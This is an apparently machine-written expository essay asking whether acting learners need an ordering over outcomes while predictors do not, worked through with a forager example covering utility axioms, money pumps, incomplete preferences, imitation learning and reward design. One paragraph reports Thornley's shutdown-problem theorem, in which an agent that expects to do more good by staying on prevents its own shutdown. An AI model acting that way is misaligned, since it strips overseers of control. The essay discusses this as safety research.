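# Do learning agents need an ordering over outcomes when predictive models do not?

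## Predicting, acting and ranking outcomes

A learning system is a program or an animal that changes its behaviour with experience. Some learning systems only forecast, such as a weather model that outputs a 70 per cent chance of rain. Others act, such as a warehouse robot that picks a route or a chess program that picks a move. Unlike systems that only forecast, systems that act seem to need a ranking of possible outcomes.

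Such a ranking, called an *ordering over outcomes*, rates states of the world, or whole histories of it, as better than, worse than or equal to one another. It may be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a reasonable person might decline to rank two more people in the world learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

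The claim is that a system that chooses actions needs an ordering over outcomes, while a system that only predicts does not. *Preferences and Utility*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, supports the first part, stating that if an agent prefers no outcome to any other, "it does not matter what the agent does". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety proposal on the second part. It describes a predictor, so far only a design, that would estimate the probability of statements about the world without preferring that any of them come true.

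A builder has to settle whether acting and predicting each require an ordering over outcomes, because the answer determines which component is given an account of what is good. If acting requires an ordering, someone must write or train one and decide where to put it, and its mistakes will affect what the system does. If predicting requires none, the builder can leave the predictor without one and treat any sign of a preference there as a fault. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone that can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, the drone may set the pizza down on a highway if its map is wrong. Changing the goal would not correct the map, and if the drone were carrying a bomb, a better map would only help it hit its target.

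### A forager at a fork

To illustrate the division, suppose a forager can follow a river or cross a field. Along the river, the chance of finding food is 0.6 and the chance of meeting a tiger is 0.01. In the field, those chances are 0.9 and 0.2. Finding food is worth 10 and meeting a tiger is worth −100. A route's score is the sum of each event's chance times its worth.

| Route | Chance of food | Chance of a tiger | Score, food 10 and tiger −100 | Score, food alone |
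|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.6 | 0.01 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 |
| Field | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9 − 20 = −11 | 9 |

The river wins by a wide margin for the forager. For a steel robot that gathers the same food but that tigers leave alone, only food counts, and the field wins 9 to 6. The four probabilities are the same for both, so choosing a route also requires assigning values to food and tigers.

### The parts of a learner

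The forager also supplies an example for each term that the question turns on.

- A *predictor* is a system whose whole output is probabilities for events or observations. Example: "0.2 for a tiger in the field today."
- A *world model* is the component that represents what will happen, including what would follow from each action. Example: "Cross the field and the chance of food is 0.9; follow the river and it is 0.6."
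- A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has seen. Example: "Hungry, at the fork: take the river."
- A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number at each step; training pushes the learner to increase the sum of those numbers over time. Example: 10 at the step where the forager eats, −100 at the step where a tiger strikes, 0 at every other step.
- A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow from a state or action. Example: 5 for setting out along the river, although the first step itself earns 0.
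- A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred gamble is the one with the higher expected number. Example: fed and safe 10, hungry and safe 0, fed but caught −90, hungry and caught −100.
- A *loss* is the number that training reduces; for a predictor it measures how badly the prediction fits the data. Example: under one common rule a forecast of 0.2 costs 1.61 if a tiger appears and 0.22 if none does.

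A predictor is easy to confuse with a world model. Suppose the forager's village keeps a record of field crossings, and villagers cross only on days when they have seen no fresh tracks. The record leaves out the tracks. Tigers appear on 2 per cent of the recorded crossings, so a predictor that fits the record well will output 0.02. If somebody is sent across regardless of tracks, the chance is 0.2. Both numbers are correct, but the first applies to crossings the villagers chose to make and the second to a crossing made whether or not there are tracks. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses different notation for the two kinds of probability. The first has the form $p(Y \mid H, A)$, the probability of a result $Y$ given a history $H$ and the fact that action $A$ occurred. The second has the form $P(Y \mid H, do(A=a))$,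 the probability of $Y$ when something sets the action to $a$ from outside. The forager needs the second to choose a route. With 0.02 in place of 0.2, the field would score 9 − 2 = 7 and beat the river, so the forager would cross the field and face a 0.2 chance of meeting tigers, even though the forecast was perfectly calibrated to the recorded crossings.

World models also differ from generic predictive models in how their forecasts are used. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as one whose forecasts feed planning, policy training or safety checks, whereas a generic predictive model's forecasts may be the end product. By that test, the same network could be a predictor in one product and a world model in another, so its label is poor evidence about the system around it.

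Researchers also disagree about what a world model includes. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the typical definition as three probability distributions, which cover the next state given the present state and the action, the observation given the state, and the reward given the state and the action. But a reward model is an *evaluator*, the general term for a component that rates how good a state, a thought or a plan is. Counting it as part of the world model would settle the claim by definition, because every world model would then contain an ordering over outcomes. A narrower definition that covers only states and observations leaves the question open. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins uses this narrower sense when he compares a world model to a map.

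Levine makes the same distinction: "Beliefs answer to what is true, goals to what is good." In his formal treatment, a world model, a policy and a utility function are three separate mathematical objects, and one can replace the utility function without changing the world model. It is less certain that learned systems can be separated this cleanly. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes the separation as standard in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), then sets out an alternative in which the description of the world and the evaluation of it emerge together from the agent's goal. On that account, a gatherer with no reason to care about tigers might never learn to tell a tiger from a deer. Its world model would have no column of tiger probabilities, so giving it a fear of tigers later would require changing the world model as well as the utility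 function.

Reward, value and utility are easily confused because all three are numbers for how good something is. A reward function scores each step as it happens. A value function forecasts total reward, and its accuracy is a matter of fact. For example, setting out along the river either does or does not bring an average total of 5. Because the value function forecasts reward, it takes its ordering from the reward function and extends it to states where nothing good or bad has happened yet. A utility function scores outcomes directly. It need not be represented inside the system, since an observer may use one simply to summarise how the system chooses.

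The same goes for orderings in general. *Values*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, notes that optimisation can be defined by an ordering without assuming that the optimising system represents that ordering internally. In the essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, an outside observer uses an ordering to count the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached. The fewer there are, the smaller the target the process hit. If the forager comes home fed and safe, the count is one of the four outcomes, and the observer can make it without looking inside the forager's head. So "this system has an ordering" can describe a component inside the system, the signal that trained it, or the pattern in its behaviour, and a builder who wants to edit the ordering needs to know which.

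### Order and distance

The forager's four outcomes, from best to worst, are fed and safe, hungry and safe, fed but caught, and hungry and caught. This ranking is *ordinal*, meaning it gives the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. If the forager knew exactly how each route would end, this ranking would be enough to choose between routes, because the better route is the one with the higher-ranked outcome.

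Many everyday tasks need only an ordering of outcomes, without magnitudes. *Agent Design Space*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a robot that fetches drinks for a man called Sam, who prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. A simple goal, such as Sam having coffee, is an ordering with only two ranks, since he either has coffee or does not. Magnitudes are needed when the robot must trade one good thing against another, such as how much mess Sam will tolerate for an exceptionally good cup. A ranking that includes magnitudes is called *cardinal*.

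Uncertainty makes the same step necessary. *Values* reduces the problem to a choice between going left, which leaves the world as it is, and going right, which may lead to something good or something bad. To choose, an agent has to know whether the chance of the good outcome is worth the risk of the bad one, and it can't work that out just from knowing that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad.

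Suppose the forager still values food at 10 but values the tiger at −12 instead of −100. The four outcomes now score 10, 0, −2 and −12, in the same order as before. The river scores 6 − 0.12 = 5.88 and the field 9 − 2.4 = 6.6, so the forager now chooses the field. The two routes tie when the tiger is worth about −15.8. Two foragers can therefore agree on every probability and on which of any two outcomes is better, and still take different routes.

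When numbers record only the order of outcomes, their averages mean nothing, because renumbering the outcomes in the same order can change which gamble has the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the outcomes, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

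The usual way to assign cardinal numbers to outcomes is through choices between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, with the chance of Cardiff rising until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Similarly, the forager's −100 means indifference between going hungry in safety and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of being fed and safe and a 1/11 chance of being hungry and caught. A forager for whom the tiger is worth −12 would take the gamble if the chance of being fed and safe were above 6/11.

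Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves every choice the same, so a utility of 5 has no meaning on its own. Utilities cannot represent every set of preferences; the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which they can.

### What a loss ranks

Training a predictor also involves a ranking, but of predictions rather than outcomes. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, which Levine calls surprise. Training a language model, a network that predicts the next word or word-fragment of a text, lowers the average surprise over a large body of human writing.

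Suppose there was a tiger on 20 of 100 past crossings of the field. One predictor gave a tiger a probability of 0.2 every time, and another gave 0.01. The first has an average log loss of 0.50 and the second 0.93, so training would favour the first without ranking a day with a tiger below a day without one.

The loss is lower when the outcome is the one the forecast made more likely, whether or not that outcome harms anyone. With a forecast of 0.2 for a tiger, the loss is 0.22 on a day without a tiger and 1.61 on a day with one, which could look like a preference for tiger-free days. But in a field where tigers appear nine days in ten and the forecast is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 on a day with a tiger and 2.30 on a day without one.

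A system trained on reward may also reduce a loss, but the programmer computes that loss from rewards, so the ordering over outcomes enters through the training data. An assessor who knows only that a system "minimises a loss" therefore cannot tell whether an ordering shaped it, and needs to find out what the loss is computed from.

The predictor's case also depends on the record being finished. No forecast made now can remove a tiger from last year's record. Levine notes that a language model's average surprise splits into the model's misfit and a part that comes from the data, which the model cannot affect. For the 100 crossings, the data's part is 0.50, and the worse predictor's remaining 0.43 is misfit. Bengio and colleagues want the data to stay fixed throughout training, with an objective that depends only on that dataset and on the probabilities assumed before seeing it. But if villagers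 read a forecast before they set out and a high number keeps them at home, the forecast changes how many tigers they meet.

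## Deciding whether a system that acts needs an ordering

A forecast that keeps villagers at home changes the world much as an action would, and predictors of that kind raise problems of their own. Systems built to act are the simpler case. Like having an ordering, needing one can mean three things, and the claims differ greatly in strength:

- The system must contain an ordering, as a component or stored ranking on which its choices depend.
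- The process that shaped the system must have applied an ordering, whether or not the system ended up with one.
- An observer can describe the system's choices by an ordering, whatever is going on inside.

A chess program that scores positions before it moves contains an ordering. A trainer who gives a dog a treat for sitting applies an ordering, though the dog may learn only a habit. An observer can predict a river's course fairly well by describing the river as ranking low ground above high ground, although nobody trained it and nothing inside it ranks anything.

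### Consistent preferences and money pumps

The best-known argument that agents need an ordering starts from choices between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the theorem's four axioms and then argues against a common use of it.

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
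- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions. If the forager prefers the river to the field, an even chance that rain will keep everyone at home should not reverse the preference.
- *Continuity*: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

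If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome $\omega$ a number, such that for any lotteries $L$ and $M$

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \ge\ \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Here $L(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ under $L$, and $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". An agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. But the theorem assumes preferences, so it cannot show that a system has any.

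The usual argument that an agent would satisfy the axioms is a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines arguments that an agent that violates some requirement of rationality would, in some situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it foresaw every choice it would be offered.

Suppose the forager prefers fish to berries, nuts to fish, and berries to nuts, and will pay one coin for each swap to a food it prefers. The forager starts with berries and 30 coins. A trader sells it fish for the berries and a coin, then nuts for the fish and a coin, then the original berries for the nuts and a coin. The forager now has the same berries and 27 coins, and after ten rounds of these trades it has the berries and no coins. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give fish a higher number than berries, nuts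 a higher number than fish, and berries a higher number than nuts.

Levine takes this as one reason to expect utility maximisers, because competition may weed out agents that lose resources in this way, even if nobody designed them to be consistent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives the known result from consumer economics that a set of purchase records is free of money pumps if and only if a well-behaved utility function explains every purchase as the best available value for the money spent.

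### Agents that leave some pairs unranked

Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent that cannot be exploited maximises expected utility. Of the theorems people cite, von Neumann and Morgenstern's does not involve exploitation. The *Dutch book* arguments, which show how to extract a sure loss from someone with inconsistent probabilities, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns *dominated* policies, which do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

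His objection centres on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two baskets of ten fish, adding an eleventh fish to either basket will make it prefer that one. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have no preference if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out.

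Preferences with gaps can still have a good deal of structure. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a set of expected utilities instead of one. Suppose a forager accepts every value for a tiger between −100 and −12, and prefers one route to another only when all those values favour it. The river route is better if the tiger's value is −100, and the field route is better if it is −12, so the forager has no preference between them. It still prefers either route to the same route with less food.

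An agent with gaps can avoid the money pump it seems vulnerable to, which Thornley takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. An agent with ten fish can swap them for a sack of grain, and then swap the grain for nine fish. If it has a gap between grain and either quantity of fish, its preferences permit both swaps, so it can end up with nine fish when it could have kept ten. But unlike the forager with the cycle, this agent never had to trade. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up ten fish, it would then refuse nine and keep the grain. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it does not prefer nine fish to grain.

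An agent needs memory to follow Thornley's policy. Suppose two agents each hold a sack of grain. One traded ten fish for it, and the other found it by the road. The policy requires the trader to refuse an offer of nine fish for the grain but permits the finder to accept it. A system that chooses only by its current holdings can't tell these cases apart. It could refuse the fish every time, but then it would behave as if it preferred the grain.

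Surprises also cause trouble for Thornley's policy, because he assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. If the grain turns out to be rotten and only nine fish or eight are left to choose from, his policy forbids both. Sami Petersen avoids this problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies. Under Petersen's rule, the agent first discards whatever it disprefers now, which removes the eight fish, and uses its history only to choose among the remaining plans. Petersen proves that an agent reasoning backwards with this rule avoids sure losses, including those its preferences merely permit, and that the result holds under uncertainty.

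Critics also worry that after enough choices, an agent following such a rule may behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. He also proves that trammelling does not occur if no new options appear, and that if they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits it. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that this only moves all the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan.

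That reply matters most to someone who, like Thornley, wants to make use of preferential gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his theorem about agents that can influence whether a shutdown button gets pressed. Under assumptions that include transitive preferences and backward reasoning, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent the shutdown. Thornley's remedy relies on preferential gaps, so it would fail if the agent's first plan removed them.

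Uncertainty creates a further difficulty for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two baskets holds fish and which holds grain, and the left basket also holds a handful of nuts, too few to settle a choice between fish and grain. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the baskets' contents. Yet the left basket offers even chances of fish with nuts or grain with nuts, while the right offers even chances of fish or grain alone. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left basket. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory under which the agent need not prefer it violates transitivity, and considers agents with gaps open to money pumps anyway. Doody's verdict and Petersen's probably differ because Petersen adds a rule for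 choosing when the agent has no preference. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that when preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of outcomes, the independence axiom conflicts with another plausible principle.

Thornley's narrow claim still holds. A commenter who disputes his essay at length concedes the claim on his definition of a coherence theorem, while calling the definition odd. The same commenter offers a small theorem of a different kind, which says that if an agent puts a price on every move from one world to another, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences contain no cycles like the one with berries, fish and nuts. Thornley accepts this, and it is about as much as arguments from exploitation can establish. An agent can avoid exploitation with a partial ordering that has no cycles, provided it also has a sensible rule for choosing between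 options the ordering doesn't rank.

Even a partial ordering is required only if the agent prefers some outcomes to others. A machine that swaps berries, fish and nuts at random and pays a coin each time has no ordering by which those payments are a loss, though its owner may have one. The commenter likewise argues that anyone who expects advanced AI to pursue goals needs separate grounds for expecting it to have goals at all.

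### Why an observer can always find a utility function

An observer can describe any policy as maximising utility. Suppose a policy picks a definite action in every situation. The observer can assign a utility of 1 to every history the policy could produce, however chance events turn out, and 0 to every other history. The policy then always gets a utility of 1, which is the maximum. Even the forager who loses 30 coins to the trader counts as a perfect maximiser, under a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the forager trades in circles and loses the coins.

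A policy that acts randomly can also count as optimal. If it might take any action at any time, every history gets a 1, so the policy ties with all others for the best. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *General agents contain world models* that theorems for inferring utilities and beliefs from choices may allow both to be assigned to a policy that acts purely at random.

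Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history, including the system's actions. The claim that a system maximises a utility function becomes testable when the observer restricts what the function can depend on. If it can depend only on the food and coins in hand, and more coins are better, no utility function fits the forager's circular trades.

To infer goals from behaviour, the observer also needs assumptions about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers worlds with $n$ states and $m$ actions. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. For any reward function on states that isn't constant, each policy is the single best one in an equal share of all possible worlds. If the reward is 1 for standing next to food and 0 elsewhere, a forager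 who walks away from every berry bush is still acting optimally in a world where doing so leads to food. An observer who doesn't know how the world works, or how the forager thinks it works, therefore learns nothing about the ordering from the policy alone.

An ordering is still worth attributing when it is much shorter than the record of behaviour and predicts what comes next. "Gets food, avoids tigers" is four words long and predicts the forager's choice at a fork nobody has visited. The function of ones and zeros can't predict that choice until someone has worked out what the policy does there.

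### What training has to compare

Learning by trial and error gives a stronger argument for an ordering. Suppose a young forager picks routes at random, and finds food at the river one day and a tiger in the field another. For these experiences to make it more likely to choose the river, something has to treat finding food as better than meeting a tiger. If every result counted the same, the forager's habits might still change, but not systematically towards food. Trial-and-error learning therefore uses an ordering, at least over the results the learner has tried.

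A learner need not contain the ordering used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a program computes the reward during training, and a builder can release the finished policy without that program. Levine also notes that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, particularly in conditions unlike those it was trained in. An assessor who finds the reward function therefore knows which ordering shaped the system, but still has to find out which ordering, if any, the system now contains.

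A learner that keeps learning while it acts has a harder time doing without an ordering, because it has to decide when to *exploit* the best option it knows and when to *explore* others. Suppose the river is worth 5 a day, as before. The field is worth 9 a day if no tigers hunt there this season and −11 a day if they do. The forager puts the chance of no tigers at 0.3 and can find out for certain by spending one day in the field.

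That day has an expected score of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 11 = −5, which is 10 less than a day at the river, but it also gives the forager a 0.3 chance of gaining 4 on every later day. With 100 days left, the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 × 99 = 118.8, far more than the 10 lost, so the forager should explore. With five days left, the expected gain is only 4.8, so the forager should stay by the river. The forager's beliefs are the same in both cases. To weigh what it might learn against the day's expected loss, the forager needs a measure of success that has magnitudes and is available while it is acting.

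A learner can also explore by a cruder rule, such as trying the other route one day in ten. It then doesn't need to know how much better one result is than another to decide when to explore, but it still needs to compare results in some way to decide which route to take on most days. A learner rewarded for curiosity also still has a measure of success, which now includes novelty.

### Where the ordering goes in imitation

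A system trained by imitation seems able to act without ranking outcomes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats learning a policy directly from demonstrations as one way to produce a system that acts, and learning a world model to plan with as another. Suppose an apprentice learns to predict which route an elder will take at the fork from 1,000 of the elder's choices. Training ranks only the apprentice's forecasts, as it does for any predictor, yet it produces a system that acts.

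The apprentice avoids tigers because the elder did. If the demonstrator had been the steel robot that tigers leave alone, the apprentice would have copied its way of crossing the field just as accurately and fared much worse. The ordering belongs to the elder and to whoever chose the elder over a more reckless teacher. If the demonstrator had tossed a coin at every fork, the apprentice would toss one too, and the arrangement would contain no ordering over outcomes. Acting therefore doesn't require an ordering, but reliably achieving a result does, and an imitator can do that by copying people who had one.

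The *Decision Transformer* moves the ordering again, this time to whoever chooses the result. A commenter on *On Goal-Models*, an essay about goals as models of how the world should be, describes how it works. Builders train a network to predict recordings of agents in action, such as games of Atari. At run time somebody supplies a result, such as a win for the player, and the system samples an action that would be likely in a recording with that result. The commenter points out that the system maximises no utility or reward and its beliefs never change, yet it does a decent job with little computation.

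In the forager's case, suppose villagers chose their routes out of habit on 1,000 days, so tracks did not affect their choices.

| Route | Days | Came home with food | Met a tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 900 | 540 | 9 |
| Field | 100 | 90 | 20 |

If someone asks the system for a day with food, it goes to the river 86 per cent of the time, because 540 of the 630 days with food were river days. If someone asks for a day with a tiger, the same network, unchanged, goes to the field 69 per cent of the time, because 20 of the 29 tiger days were field days. The ordering comes from the request and has only two ranks: days that match it and days that do not. If the request is for a high score in a game, whoever wrote the scoring rule has also supplied part of the ordering.

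As the commenter mentions, the system does not reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the result, and the example shows this flaw too. For food alone, the field is better, 0.9 against 0.6, but the system seldom goes there because the villagers seldom did. An agent that compared the correct probabilities of food would take the field every time. The system is also easily misled about cause and effect. If it were trained on the earlier record, in which villagers crossed the field only when they had seen no tracks, it would treat the field as nearly free of tigers.

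### When the ordering has to be inside

A system can therefore act usefully with no ordering inside it. The apprentice acts from habit, and the Decision Transformer acts from a record when given a request. Levine's thermostat, which is simpler still, keeps a room warm only while it is wired as the engineer expected. If somebody connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it chills the room further whenever the temperature drops.

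To keep the room warm after the rewiring, a system would need to represent its goal separately from the switch it usually presses. That representation can be very simple. *On Goal-Models* describes a rocket aimed at a target that constantly checks whether it is on track and corrects its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in any particular direction. Its ordering might only rank "on course" above "off course".

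The system itself needs an ordering over outcomes in only two cases. The first is when it has to choose between plans that neither it nor its demonstrators have tried. It has no habit to follow and no record to match, so it needs a standard for comparing the predicted results while it is running. That standard can come from a user and last for a single task. The second is when a continual learner has to decide whether to explore, as the forager did.

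### What general goals require of a world model

Conversely, Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees its full state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal might be reaching one place and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

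Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Anyone who can query the policy with different goals can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent dilemmas. Suppose the unknown is the chance of meeting a tiger when crossing the field. The agent can either step left first and then meet a tiger on at most $k$ of 100 crossings, or step right first and then meet one on more than $k$. The agent in the theorem pursues any goal it is given, even one a real forager would avoid. A competent agent chooses the easier target, so it steps right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large. If it switches near $k = 20$, we can infer from its choices alone that it acts on a chance of about 0.2.

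With a true chance of 0.2 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.18. The bound is less informative for rare events. At the river, where the chance of a tiger is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.015. This is larger than the chance itself, so a competent agent could have missed the river's tigers altogether.

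The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent only pursues goals about what happens immediately after its first action, its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. An agent picking the likelier of two routes to food only has to compare the two chances, so its choice doesn't show how large either one is.

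They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the world was tiny.

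The original proof covers only agents that fully observe their environment and never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a weaker guarantee. With a transition probability of 0.2, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error bound rises from 0.04 to about 0.07. A general agent therefore cannot avoid learning how its world works by randomising.

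Much of an agent's need for a world model comes from having to serve many orderings. An agent with one fixed ordering can get by with a small part of a model, while one that must serve whichever ordering it receives needs nearly all of it. For an agent that is optimal for a single reward function, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* calculates that the policy contains $n \log m$ bits of information, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, enough to specify the right action in each state. That world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and as *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* notes, specifying real numbers exactly would take infinitely many bits.

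None of this supplies the agent with an ordering. In the theorem, each goal is given to the agent from outside and sorts histories into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, but they don't assume any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They also don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, since they show only that its policy contains the information. The theorem therefore shows that competence at many long-range goals implies a good predictive model, but not that having such a model implies having goals.

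### A procedure for a given system

A builder or assessor can work through the following questions in order.

1. *What counts as an outcome?* Settle this before asking whether the system ranks outcomes. If whole histories count, actions included, some utility function will always fit and the answer is worthless. Restrict outcomes to the things that matter, such as food, injuries or money.
2. *What did training compare?* If it compared the results of actions, the reward or selection rule holds the ordering that shaped the system. If it compared predicted actions with recorded ones, look at the demonstrators and at whoever chose them.
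3. *What does somebody supply at run time?* A prompt, a target score or a stated goal may be the whole ordering. Try a harmful one in simulation, as with the request for a tiger, because a system that serves any request offers no protection of its own.
4. *Does the system weigh untried plans, or continue to learn while it acts?* If it does either, it needs a measure of success while it runs, and the builder should know which component holds it. If it does neither, it may contain no ordering at all.
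5. *Does it leave some pairs unranked?* If so, check that it remembers what it has turned down, or has some other rule that stops it trading ten fish for nine.
6. *Does it still reach the same result when the usual means change?* Rewire the heater, in simulation if necessary. If the system finds another way to warm the room, treat it as containing both an ordering and a model of what its actions do. If it chills the room, a habit is enough to explain what it did before.

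## Writing the ordering as a reward function

Designers usually give a learner an ordering by writing a reward function before training starts. The forager receives 10 for eating and −100 for a tiger attack. These numbers imply that ten meals make up for one attack, that a second attack is exactly as bad as the first, and that a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of food offsets a one-point increase in the chance of an attack. A designer who disagrees with any of these has written the wrong reward function, even though food is positive and tigers are negative.

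The designer could write down behaviour instead, but behaviours combine badly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat in a maze. One path is best for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another is best for the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals first and then planning gives a path that collects all three.

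### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received step by step. If he is right, the designer only has to find the right numbers, but otherwise some orderings can't be expressed by any choice of numbers.

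In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences the hypothesis holds for. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's.

If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), every history has a utility. This already yields a kind of reward, since the reward for a step can be the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But computing it may require remembering everything that has ever happened. Designers nearly always write *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences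 must also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \ \sim\ \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are distributions over histories, $t$ is a single step, $t\cdot A$ is $A$ with that step placed in front, and $\sim$ means "equally good". The number $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount* that the step applies to whatever follows it. The axiom is easier to read in utilities, where it becomes

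$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

Putting the same step in front of two futures may multiply the gap between them by the discount, but may not change it in any other way. If fish is 10 better than berries and the discount is always 0.9, then fish tomorrow must be 9 better than berries tomorrow, whatever happens today. If the discount is 1, an agent with equal chances of two futures doesn't mind which of them the step delays.

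Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give every history the utility $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step, $t$, plus the discounted utility of the rest, $h$.

A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the forager prefers fish to nuts for a single meal, but prefers nuts if its last meal was fish. Adding a fish meal before both options reverses the preference, but multiplying by a discount between 0 and 1 can't turn a positive difference in value into a negative one. If the designer sets the reward to 3 for fish and 2 for nuts, the forager will eat fish at every meal.

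The designer can repair this by adding the last meal to the state. "Fish after fish" and "fish after nuts" are then different steps, and each can have its own reward. Bowling and colleagues show that the same repair works for some attitudes to risk. In their example, chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 more. A designer who cares only about the average total wants the agent to choose 1 every time, but one who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average wants it to choose whichever number chance did not give, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if its state records what chance gave it.

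### Budgets and strict priorities

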